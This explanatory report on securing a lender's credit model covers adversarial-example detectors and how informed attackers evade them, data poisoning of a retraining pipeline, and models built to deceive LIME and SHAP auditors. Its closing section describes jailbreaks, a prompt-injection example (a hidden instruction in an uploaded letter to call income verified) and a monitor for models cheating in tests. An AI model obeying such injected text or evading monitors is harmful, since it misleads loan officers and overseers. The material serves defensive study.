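Two correct implementations can give different reasons for the same decision. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* notes that the path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP can explain equivalent trees differently. Suppose that, of 100 past applicants, 40 had low incomes, 30 had high debts and 24 had both, and the model declines only applicants with both. One tree checks income first and another checks debt first, but they always make the same decision. Their explanations can still differ enough to change the main reason given for declining an applicant.

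For a declined applicant, the contributions to the decision (1 for declined, against an average of 0.24) are:

| Method | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that checks income first | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Path-dependent, tree that checks debt first | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Background TreeSHAP, either tree | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Each row sums to 0.76, so all three pass the completeness test. The path-dependent results differ because the second check in each tree uses counts of only the applicants who reached it, and low-income applicants more often had high debts. Background TreeSHAP gives the same answer for both trees, but it does so by evaluating combinations of income and debt that may be rare.

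No automatic test can decide which row is right, because each measures something slightly different. Sena and Azevedo used Kernel SHAP as their standard, so their results measure agreement with that method, not whether the explanations are correct. If the lender has a legal duty to give reasons, it should choose the method and baseline before release and record why. It could also run a second method on a sample of declined applications and count how often the main reason changes. If the reason changes often, the lender should send applicants a counterfactual that it has checked against the model.

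## Can attacks be detected and answered after deployment?

A live service can reject impossible inputs and slow down attackers who need many queries, but it can't reliably recognise a single well-made adversarial example. Published detectors have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, so its value depends largely on how the company responds to them.

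### Checking one request at a time

Ordinary input checks are the simplest defence. The lender can reject an application that lists more years in the current job than the applicant's age, and can compare declared income with bank statements or payroll records. The income comparison is more useful than any detector, because an applicant gains nothing by overstating an income that the lender verifies.

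*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for such measures in general. It reviews reported real-world attacks, mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and pairs them with changes in system design that could have reduced the risk.

If the lender can't verify a field, a plausible false value gets through. Statistical detectors try to catch such inputs by looking for values that are unusual compared with the training data, or for unusual model behaviour. One kind adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's class scores change. According to *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), earlier researchers had observed that the scores of adversarial examples are less stable under noise than those of ordinary images. The lender could run this test on payslip photographs, but each one would require several extra predictions.

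### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can attack it and the model together. The attacker adds a term to the attack's loss that measures how suspicious the input looks to the detector, so the same gradient steps that change the prediction also make the input look less suspicious. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) applied this idea to ten published detectors and defeated all of them.

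*Are Odds Really Odd?* did the same to the noise test, using adversarial examples whose scores were nearly as stable as those of ordinary images. The researchers then trained a new detector on these examples and attacked it too. The new detector caught 1.7% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images, which is worse than flagging images at random.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that such failures are to be expected, because a robust detector could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build. The proof assumes that, for any input altered by up to a distance ε, either the detector rejects it or the model labels it correctly. An input altered by up to ε/2 can then be classified by searching everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts, and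 using that point's label. The search will succeed because the original input, which the detector accepts, is within range. Any point it finds is within ε of the original, so the label is correct. The search would take far too long in practice. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

Attacks of this kind used to require an expert, but AI agents can now do part of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises and 9 of 51 from researchers' own code. Language models have since become much better at programming, so an agent would probably break more of these defences now.

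The lender should therefore test a detector as it tests the model, using an attack designed to fool both. A detection rate measured only on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector is an upper limit on the rate for attacks that were.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary requests:

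| | Attacks | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 |

About 100,000 alarms contain 90 attacks, so an alarm is real about once in 1,100 times. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, the company would need more than 1,000 analysts. In general, if b is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

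d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When the share of requests that are attacks (b) is tiny, the false-alarm rate (f) determines what share of alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine ordinary requests in a million. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with a rare exception at one in 1,000.

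Security researchers call ignoring b the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes an example, in which a team tested its detector for malicious computer commands and found far more false positives than it had expected. The team still advised against tuning the model much further, because it would then miss more attacks, and preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms.

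That advice is reasonable only if the number of alarms is manageable. The lender receives 10,000 applications a day and approves 8,000. The detector needs to screen only those 8,000, because an attacker wants approval. If ten of them are attacks, the same detector catches nine and raises about 80 false alarms. About one alarm in ten is real, and a few staff could check them all.

### Query patterns and rate limits

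Many black-box attacks need hundreds or thousands of similar queries, which are easier to notice than one altered input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem intended to produce an adversarial example. It also introduced query blinding, which attackers can use to disguise their queries so that the defence doesn't connect them.

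*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes the problems with later versions. A detector that follows each account separately misses an attacker who uses several. Blacklight, a well-known detector, avoids this by comparing a short fingerprint of each query with those of all earlier queries. But harmless queries, such as successive frames from a security camera, can also be alike. Lee and colleagues also found a simple way to make an attacker's queries look different to Blacklight.

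Their own detector also tests whether the model's scores follow a pattern over time. Scores during an attack do, because the attacker chooses each query in light of the previous answer, whereas scores for camera frames should not. The detector found all the attack sequences in their experiments with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.42 for earlier detectors. Even so, if the lower rate applied to customer accounts, a service with 100,000 honest customers would flag up to 6,000 of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) formalises the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms by deriving upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors.

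The second test would work less well for loans, because honest applicants also respond to earlier answers. An applicant refused 20,000 dollars may well ask for 15,000. The lender can instead look at which fields change. An honest applicant can choose a different loan amount but not a different income, so three applications from one person in a week with incomes of 48,000, 53,000 and 57,000 dollars deserve a check.

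Rate limits slow attacks without the lender having to recognise them. If the lender allows three applications per verified person each month, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take one person almost 28 years, or require 334 verified identities to finish in a month. The lender can also return only its decision, not the score. According to Lee and colleagues, attacks that use only the decision can need tens of thousands of queries. Neither measure stops an applicant who succeeds on the second try, or an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute model.

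### What to do with a suspicious request

The lender could send flagged applications to a loan officer. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 89 alarms a day would take about 30 hours, or four full-time staff. An attacker could overload them by submitting a thousand odd-looking applications, so the lender has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. If it approves the overflow automatically, an attacker could flood the queue to get applications approved without review.

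The lender could also fall back on a simpler model for flagged applications and send only the borderline ones to staff. The most useful kind would ignore the self-declared fields and use only the credit file. It would be less accurate, but overstating income would not affect it.

Attackers also learn from an immediate rejection that they were detected. Lee and colleagues discuss OARS, an attack that needs feedback to adapt its queries and avoid detection. A lender reveals less if it answers every application after the same delay and sends no separate message for suspected fraud.

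Malware and spam filters provide most of the public evidence on defences in use. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites two cases of security researchers evading detectors. Skylight Cyber showed in 2019 that adversarial inputs could get past existing malware detection. A team at Palo Alto Networks made generic changes to malware-generated domain names to evade the neural networks that recognise them. Both were demonstrations, but they show that the weakness is not limited to laboratory models.

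Gmail's filter is the best-documented case of a company fixing such a weakness. The most advanced scanners are too slow to run on every attachment, so the filter uses Magika to choose a scanner for each. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should make attacks harder until the model is no longer the weakest part of the system, so they did not try to make Magika fully robust. Google's deployment shows that the defence was practical enough for a very large service, but not how well it works against criminals. Facebook's layered spam detection also makes attacks harder without having to identify inputs as adversarial.

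Special defences are harder to justify where attackers have little access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defences against gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors have large drawbacks and little benefit.

### Adversarial training and its costs

A company can also make the model itself harder to fool. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the usual objective of adversarial training:

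min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. For the payslip network, PGD would do the inner search on each batch of photographs.

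With K steps of PGD, each batch needs K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes instead of one of each, so ten-step training takes 11 times the computation. Extra processors can't run the steps at the same time, because each step needs the result of the one before. Running time can increase by less than this, because some of it goes to other tasks. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply that 40-step training took about 110 seconds per pass through the data, roughly 20 times as long as ordinary training, while the paper's own method took 12.7 seconds. Training with one-step FGSM is faster still, but *SORA* (2026) notes that it suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists FGSM but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

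Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs by more than papers suggest, because they rarely report how an ordinary model performs on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models on four benchmarks. On average, the adversarially trained classifiers were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. When only models of the same design were compared, the gap was 4 to 14 points. The gap to the best ordinary model was 7.7 to 29.5 points, but that figure also reflects differences in design and training data.

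In a comparison of models up to 2024, the most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the figures were 78.80% and 62.12%, with attacks limited to half the perturbation budget. More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors.

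The cost seems to be smaller for loan data. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used about 396,000 loans from the platform Lending Club. Their attacks could change only fields that an applicant might manipulate, such as income, debt ratio and the purpose of the loan. The results for one of their three models, a transformer (a type of neural network), were as follows, measured by AUC:

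| Training data | Ordinary loans | PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With PGD examples | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With a mix of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, while random corruption sets some values to their extremes. Training on PGD examples barely affected performance on ordinary loans but did not help against random corruption.

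The 0.976 looks too good, because the model separated good loans from bad ones better under attack than without one. The attack altered only loans that had defaulted, and by a similar amount each time. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model partly learned to recognise the alteration, which made those loans easier to identify. A real applicant who overstated income by a different amount might not leave the same trace. The DeepFool results are a better guide to robustness. A team can also test with an attack the model wasn't trained on, such as the combination of gradients and search that *TabularBench* (2024) uses for tabular models.

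None of the three models was a boosted tree ensemble like the lender's. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Romano and colleagues, 2023) adapts adversarial training to such trees. The team, mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used real card transactions. Their attack edits what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, the time or the card, and then recalculates the features that depend on it. If a card's spending in the past hour is 1,200 dollars and the attack cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Each change carries a penalty based on interviews with fraud experts, and the penalty is far higher for switching to another stolen card than for hiding a location.

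Adversarial training prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks but reduced performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack. The attacks were simulated, so the study can't show how much fraud the method would prevent.

### A pipeline that retrains itself

In May 2026, Bouras and colleagues, whose digit classifier earlier illustrated the danger of testing with a weak attack, proposed a system that starts adversarial training automatically. A user uploads a trusted dataset to a registry, and Kubeflow trains a classifier on it. The system stores the model with its accuracy on unaltered data, and the live service compares its current accuracy with this baseline. If accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, a "defender" component makes Kubeflow load the model and continue training it on PGD examples.

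The simulated attacker is an insider who can copy the model from storage. The insider uses FGSM to create altered digits and uploads them to the dataset registry. With equal budgets for the attack and the training, the results were:

| Budget | Original model under attack | Retrained model under a new attack | Retrained model, unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 92.42% | 99.18% |
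| 0.20 | 48.36% | 88.57% | 98.96% |
| 0.25 | 33.43% | 83.27% | 98.83% |

Robustness was generally highest when the training budget equalled or slightly exceeded the attack's. A live service would have to estimate the attacker's budget, because a fall in accuracy doesn't reveal it.

The trigger is the weakest part of the design. Measuring live accuracy requires the correct labels, and the paper doesn't explain where the service gets them. The lender gets its labels months late and never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. By the time measured accuracy fell, the attackers would have had their money for months. Checking the incomes of a few hundred randomly chosen approved applicants each month would reveal an increase in false declarations much sooner.

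The trigger also misses rare attacks. Suppose the digit classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs and 33% accurate under the strongest attack. Its overall accuracy falls by five percentage points only if attacks make up about 8% of inputs. With 100 attacks among 10 million requests, accuracy would fall by at most a thousandth of a percentage point.

When accuracy does fall, someone has to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because an attack is only one possibility. A recession could increase defaults among applicants who told the truth, and adversarial training would not correct for that. Faulty data is another possible cause. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a practitioner described a change to a database query that could have cost close to millions of euros, although nothing in the pipeline visibly broke. Interviewees stressed that automated monitoring alone can't establish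 whether a live model is working correctly.

Attackers can also exploit automatic retraining, because anyone who can cause a fall in accuracy can decide when the company retrains. Repeated false triggers could be expensive. Bouras and colleagues' retraining needs about 42 times as much computation as the original training, because it makes twice as many passes through the data and uses 20 PGD steps.

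Poisoning is a more serious risk if the pipeline retrains on recent data. Suppose a dishonest broker files 300 sham loans from supposed employees of one small firm and repays them all. These make up only 3% of 10,000 recent loans, but if the lender has just 20 genuine loans from that firm's employees, 94% of the new model's training data on the firm comes from the broker. IBM's *Becoming the trainer* treats the training environment as a target too. An insider who can upload files to a dataset registry, as in Bouras and colleagues' scenario, could poison the data without filing sham loans.

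A safer pipeline would let an alarm trigger retraining but not the release of the new model. The lender could retrain on data from before the fall in accuracy, limit the number of loans from any one broker, and test the new model on loans whose details staff have verified. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes rules that block an update if the model's origin can't be verified. While staff investigate, the lender could return to an earlier model if the fault is new, or send more applications to loan officers if the earlier model has the same weakness.

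## Do robustness tools and explanation tools help or hinder each other?

Robustness and explanation tools can help each other while a team is developing a model, but they often interfere with each other in a live service. Adversarial training makes an image model's gradients easier to interpret, and unusual explanations can reveal a crude attack. But attackers can change an explanation without changing the prediction, and a dishonest developer can build a model that deceives LIME and SHAP. Detailed explanations also help outsiders copy a model or learn about the people whose data trained it.

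### Readable gradients from adversarial training

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained image networks. The gradient shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss, so a picture of it is a simple explanation. The pictures from ordinary networks looked like noise, while those from adversarially trained networks followed edges and other details that a person would notice. This held for handwritten digits, small photographs and a subset of ImageNet.

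A mathematical example in the same paper suggests why. One feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are each only slightly related to it. An ordinary classifier combines the weak features and exceeds 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them a little can make it wrong almost every time. A robust classifier relies on the one strong feature, so it is easier to explain and stays at 95% accuracy with or without the attack. In this example, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

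Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found that the gradients of adversarially trained models did better on quantitative measures of interpretability, but that more interpretable gradients came with lower test accuracy. A team that wants only readable gradients may lose little accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training with a small perturbation budget already produces them at about the accuracy of an ordinary model, though the resulting model is not very robust.

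Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory", and the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about human-like gradients rest mostly on visualisations. Such gradients might help the lender's staff check which part of a payslip photograph the network classified as altered. The finding does not apply to the loan model, because its trees have no useful gradients.

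### Detecting attacks by their explanations

Explanation tools might help detect attacks if a network relies on unusual features to label an attacked image. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for a classifier's internal layers and trained a second network to recognise the patterns that attacks leave in those values. They reported high detection accuracy on two image datasets, including for attack methods not used in training.

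AmI, a similar detector for face recognition, failed badly. It finds the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, makes a copy of the network that gives them more weight, and rejects any image for which the two networks give different results. Its developers reported detecting 85% to 98% of attacks. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced the detection rate to zero without targeting the detector. The attack generated high-confidence adversarial examples for the original network until one also fooled the copy, which took a median of 25 attempts. AmI also wrongly rejected 9.9% of ordinary images.

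Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, traced AmI's reported success to one setting, which controls how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. AmI caught 19% of one kind of attack with the default value and 97% with another. Matching the published figures for six attacks took five different values, and a defender can't choose the right one without knowing the attack. Another value caught the examples that had escaped at the default, but by Ma and Ye's counts it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the original network had classified correctly. The results also varied with the operating system and software framework, which is awkward for a pipeline that moves models between machines.

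An informed attacker can go further and choose the explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, searched for an input x that minimises:

L(f(x), c) + λ × D(g(x), m), with x within ε of the original

Here f is the classifier, c the wrong label the attacker wants, g(x) the explanation and m the explanation the attacker wants people to see. L and D measure how far the label and the explanation are from those targets, and λ sets the balance between them. If m is the explanation of the unaltered image, the attacked image looks normal to an attribution detector and to a person checking the explanation. The attack had full access to the model and worked on four major types of explainer. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) achieved a similar result without that access.

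Zhang and colleagues found that such inputs often fail to fool a different type of explainer, so running two types could help. An attacker who knew about both could design inputs to fool both.

Recent detector papers pay more attention to informed attackers. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how often attacks succeed, so that a weak attack doesn't make a detector look good. Detection rates can still be modest. On network traffic, the detector in *Extending XReason* (2025) used logic-based explanations and caught 61% of 2,821 successful attacks. The lender could treat unusual attributions as one reason to send an application to staff, but shouldn't clear a suspicious application because its explanation looks normal.

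### Same prediction, different explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked only the explanation. Their method resembles PGD, but each step increases the difference between the original explanation and the new one, and the result counts only if the predicted label stays the same. In one example, the region marked as most important in the explanation moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still identified the truck correctly.

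Even random noise changed the explanations substantially. The researchers took 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and changed each pixel slightly at random. For all three explanation methods tested, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more, and Integrated Gradients resisted them best. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), small amounts of noise barely changed a digit classifier's probabilities but considerably changed the explanations, with LIME's changing the most.

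Ghorbani and colleagues stress that both explanations may be accurate, because a complex network can rely on different pixels for two nearly identical images. Their analysis predicts that the effect grows with the number of input features, and explanations for smaller images were less fragile. A loan model with 20 features should therefore be less exposed than an image network, though Tolay found in a stability test that explanations of tree models can change too.

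Robust accuracy can't reveal a changed explanation when the prediction stays the same. Explanations therefore need their own robustness test wherever somebody could gain by altering them. For example, a broker might want the loan officer reviewing a flagged application to see harmless reasons. The lender can reuse its exhaustive search of income and job-tenure values. For each of the 338 combinations that leaves the decision unchanged, it would recompute the contributions and check whether the main reason has changed. At the batch speed Tolay measured for XGBoost, 1,000 loans would take less than two minutes.

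Some changes are correct, since a higher income should alter income's contribution. The lender should look for changes in unrelated reasons, such as missed payments dropping off the list when only income has changed.

### Models that deceive LIME and SHAP

The model's owner can also be the attacker. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model with artificial inputs. They built a wrapper from a biased model, a harmless model, and a classifier that tells real inputs from artificial ones. The wrapper uses the biased model for decisions about real people and the harmless model for most of the explainer's queries.

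The team tested this on three datasets, with biased models that used only race or gender. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in making a harmless feature look most important, or in SHAP's case in moving the sensitive feature out of first place:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Real cases decided as the biased model would, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
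| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME matched the biased model's decisions every time. Fooling SHAP was harder and meant making the model less biased, as the last column shows. Using 5 or 15 background rows instead of the expected 10 did not protect SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to counter the attack.

This matters most to a lender that buys a model or a regulator that can only query one. Either could compare the decisions for men and women on real applications, where the bias remains visible. An auditor with the model file could also find the second model and the switch.

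The lender's own defences could accidentally cause the same error. Suppose the service diverts implausible applications to a simpler fallback model. Kernel SHAP creates many implausible applicants, so its explanation would partly describe the fallback. A detector that looks for bursts of similar queries could also flag the explainer as an attacker, because one explanation can require thousands of queries. The explainer should bypass the input checks and directly query the model that made the decision. TreeSHAP avoids both problems because it sends no queries.

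### Copying a model through its explanations

An explanation contains more information than a decision, so an outsider needs fewer queries to copy the model. In the simplest case, a linear model, suppose debt adds 8 percentage points to the score of an applicant who owes 20,000 dollars and 3 points to the score of one who owes 15,000. Together, these explanations show that every 1,000 dollars of debt adds one point, measured from a baseline of 12,000 dollars. Each explanation covers all the features, so two applications that differ in every feature reveal the whole model.

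*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measured how much gradient explanations help someone copy a neural network. The copy was trained to match both the original's outputs and its gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. Copying larger networks took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without. Smoothing the gradients, as some explainers do, made practically no difference.

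Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including 13 on copying models. Counterfactuals are especially useful to attackers because they show where a model's decision changes. One attack used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with about 93% of the original's predictions on census data. Another recovered decision trees and random forests exactly from counterfactuals, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. Attacks that used LIME or SHAP worked well on some simple models, including a logistic regression that took 100 queries to copy, but needed broader data for complex trees.

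The lender's model, with its several hundred trees, would probably be harder to copy from SHAP values than a linear model. But an attacker who succeeded could use the copy to prepare transfer attacks, so the lender's threat model should list the explain endpoint as part of the attacker's access. A counterfactual can help a dishonest applicant even without a copy. If it shows that the model would have approved them with $4,000 more income, they know how much to overstate their income next time.

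### What explanations reveal about people

Shokri, Strobel and Zick used gradient explanations for membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the training data (*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, 2019). Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records affect the prediction less. The feature contributions for those records therefore vary less, and the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if this variation is below a chosen threshold.

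The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on datasets about income and diabetic patients, which had far fewer features. The shopping model had memorised much of its training data, with 100% accuracy in training and 75% in testing, while the income model scored 85% on both. A large gap between training and test accuracy is a warning sign that the lender can easily check for.

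In a smaller experiment, LIME explanations revealed nothing about the training data, but Shokri and colleagues regard this as a possible flaw, because if a model has memorised its training data, a good explanation ought to reflect that. They also cite research showing that adversarially robust models are more vulnerable to membership inference, so a team that adopts adversarial training should repeat its privacy tests.

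Results since then have been uneven. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on home-equity credit data that used the distance between each applicant and their counterfactual. It identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the people outside it. In several tests on two other datasets, it performed about as well as guessing. *DeepLeak* (2026) examined 15 explanation methods. According to Oksuz and colleagues, its countermeasures, which clip, mask or add noise to explanations, reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

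Explanations can also reveal private information about the person they describe, even if that person was never in the training data. In the linear example, anyone who knows the weight and the baseline can calculate a debt of 20,000 dollars from a contribution of 8 points. Oksuz and colleagues report that researchers used Shapley values from Google, Microsoft and IBM tools to estimate customers' private inputs. The lender should therefore protect stored explanations as carefully as the applications.

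### Who may call the explain endpoint

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, recommends access by role, limits on queries and monitoring, according to Oksuz and colleagues. For the lender, that could mean:

| Caller | What the endpoint returns | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The main reasons in words, in order | Own application only, with one fixed answer |
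| Loan officer | Rounded contributions | Assigned cases only, no invented applications |
| Developer or validator | Exact contributions | Internal network, with every request logged |
| Outside auditor | Exact contributions and the model file | Supervised access under contract |

Rounding alone gives weak protection. If the linear model's contributions were rounded to whole points, an attacker could compare two applicants whose debts differ by 50,000 dollars and still find the weight to within 2%. Adding noise can also fail. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, altering the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Attackers can average out random noise by submitting the same application repeatedly, so each application should have one fixed answer. A short list of reasons in words reveals much less. Any counterfactual should mention only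 fields that the lender verifies.

Switching off the explanation endpoint doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can run LIME on ordinary predictions. The lender should hide exact scores too. It could also train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) examines this as a defence against membership inference from explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point out that differential privacy doesn't protect a new applicant's inputs or stop someone from copying the model, and that it can make both predictions and explanations worse.

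Before choosing how detailed its explanations should be, the lender can run the same copying and membership attacks with and without them. The difference in success rates is the risk that the explanations add. Oksuz and colleagues cite a strong membership attack that still beat older methods after its designers removed the explanations, so its full success rate would overstate that risk.

### The case for open explanations

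Restrictions also have drawbacks. An applicant who sees only "missed payments" can't tell whether one wrongly recorded payment led to the rejection, or how close they came to approval. Outside researchers can't collect detailed explanations from many applicants to look for patterns of discrimination. Milli and colleagues observe that secrecy is itself a reason people demand explanations. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, hiding the bias depended on auditors being able only to query the model.

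Shokri and colleagues ask whether explanation and privacy must conflict. Their experiments with explanations that cite training records suggest that the conflict may harm minorities most, because either their data are more likely to be exposed or they receive poorer explanations. The researchers consider copying a model unavoidable as long as people can use it, but see leaks of training data as an unwanted side effect of current methods.

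That distinction helps the lender decide what to withhold. If a rival copies the model, the lender bears most of the loss, so the risk of copying is a poor reason to deny a declined applicant a useful answer. The risk of leaking other customers' data is a better reason to limit explanations, because those customers get nothing in return for bearing it. Even then, the lender should first try to reduce how much the model memorises and remove unnecessary precision, and give applicants as much detail as it can without failing its privacy tests.

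## What changes when the deployed model is a large language model?

When the deployed model is a large language model, a team can still block a release, register each version and monitor the live service, but most of the tests in the pipeline have to change. The team can no longer limit attacks with a perturbation budget or mark every answer against a correct label, and feature attributions are not very informative for long texts. Many companies also rent the model from a supplier, so they can't inspect it and may not know when it changes.

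Suppose the lender adds an assistant that answers customers' questions and summarises their uploaded letters and bank statements for loan officers. The assistant runs on an outside supplier's language model, which the lender's software calls over the internet.

### Open-ended inputs

The lender could test every useful change to a loan application because the applicant controlled only two fields, but a customer can type anything into the assistant. Text also has no natural measure of distance, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

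The main attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its developer or operator has forbidden. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads as part of its task. For example, an applicant might upload an employer's letter containing a hidden instruction to describe the income as verified. The risk is greater if the assistant can take actions such as sending emails or looking up accounts, because the attack can then trigger those actions as well as distort a summary.

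Attributions fail for a different reason. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a loan file might contain 5,000 of them. With its default settings, Kernel SHAP would test 2 × 5,000 + 2,048 = 12,048 altered versions of the file. At two seconds per call, that takes almost seven hours, and the result would be 5,000 small numbers for one word of the summary. A developer who has the model's parameters could compute gradients much faster, but would get an equally unreadable list. Removing one document at a time and checking whether the summary changes is more useful, and takes only ten extra calls for a file of ten documents.

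### Attack suites as release checks

Several open-source suites automate attacks on language models, including NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and Promptfoo, which comes from a start-up of the same name. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends using Promptfoo to find misuse and security risks before deployment and to complement ordinary quality tests.

A run starts with a set of attack prompts, written by hand or generated by another language model. The suite sends each prompt to the application under test and records the answer. An automatic judge, usually a language model with written criteria, labels each attempt a success or a failure. The suite then calculates the fraction of attempts that succeeded, and the pipeline blocks the release if that fraction exceeds a threshold.

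The lender should test attacks on the whole assistant, including its instructions, document reader and guardrails, because a supplier's test of the model alone gives little evidence of how the assistant would handle a forged letter. The lender also needs separate limits on attack success rates for different harms. It might accept a 5% rate for attacks that try to make the assistant write poetry, but only 0% for attacks that try to reveal another customer's account.

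The lender can often test for the most serious harms without using a language model as judge. It can put a fictitious customer with a unique account number in the test database and search every answer for that number. It can also check the logs for emails that the assistant should not have sent. The test suite should include harmless questions too, or an assistant that refused everything would pass.

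### Judge errors, repeated attempts and old prompts

A judge that makes few mistakes can still badly distort a low success rate. If a is the true rate, d the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is:

m = d × a + f × (1 − a)

With a = 2%, d = 90% and f = 3%, the measured rate m is 4.7%, and more than half of the recorded successes are mistakes. Staff can estimate d and f by marking a few hundred answers by hand, then recover the true rate from a = (m − f) / (d − f). They should make sure the sample includes enough successful attacks, because a random one would contain very few.

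The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took similar care with an automatic monitor for detecting cheating by models in its tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against cases they had found by hand, but they still treat its counts as lower bounds.

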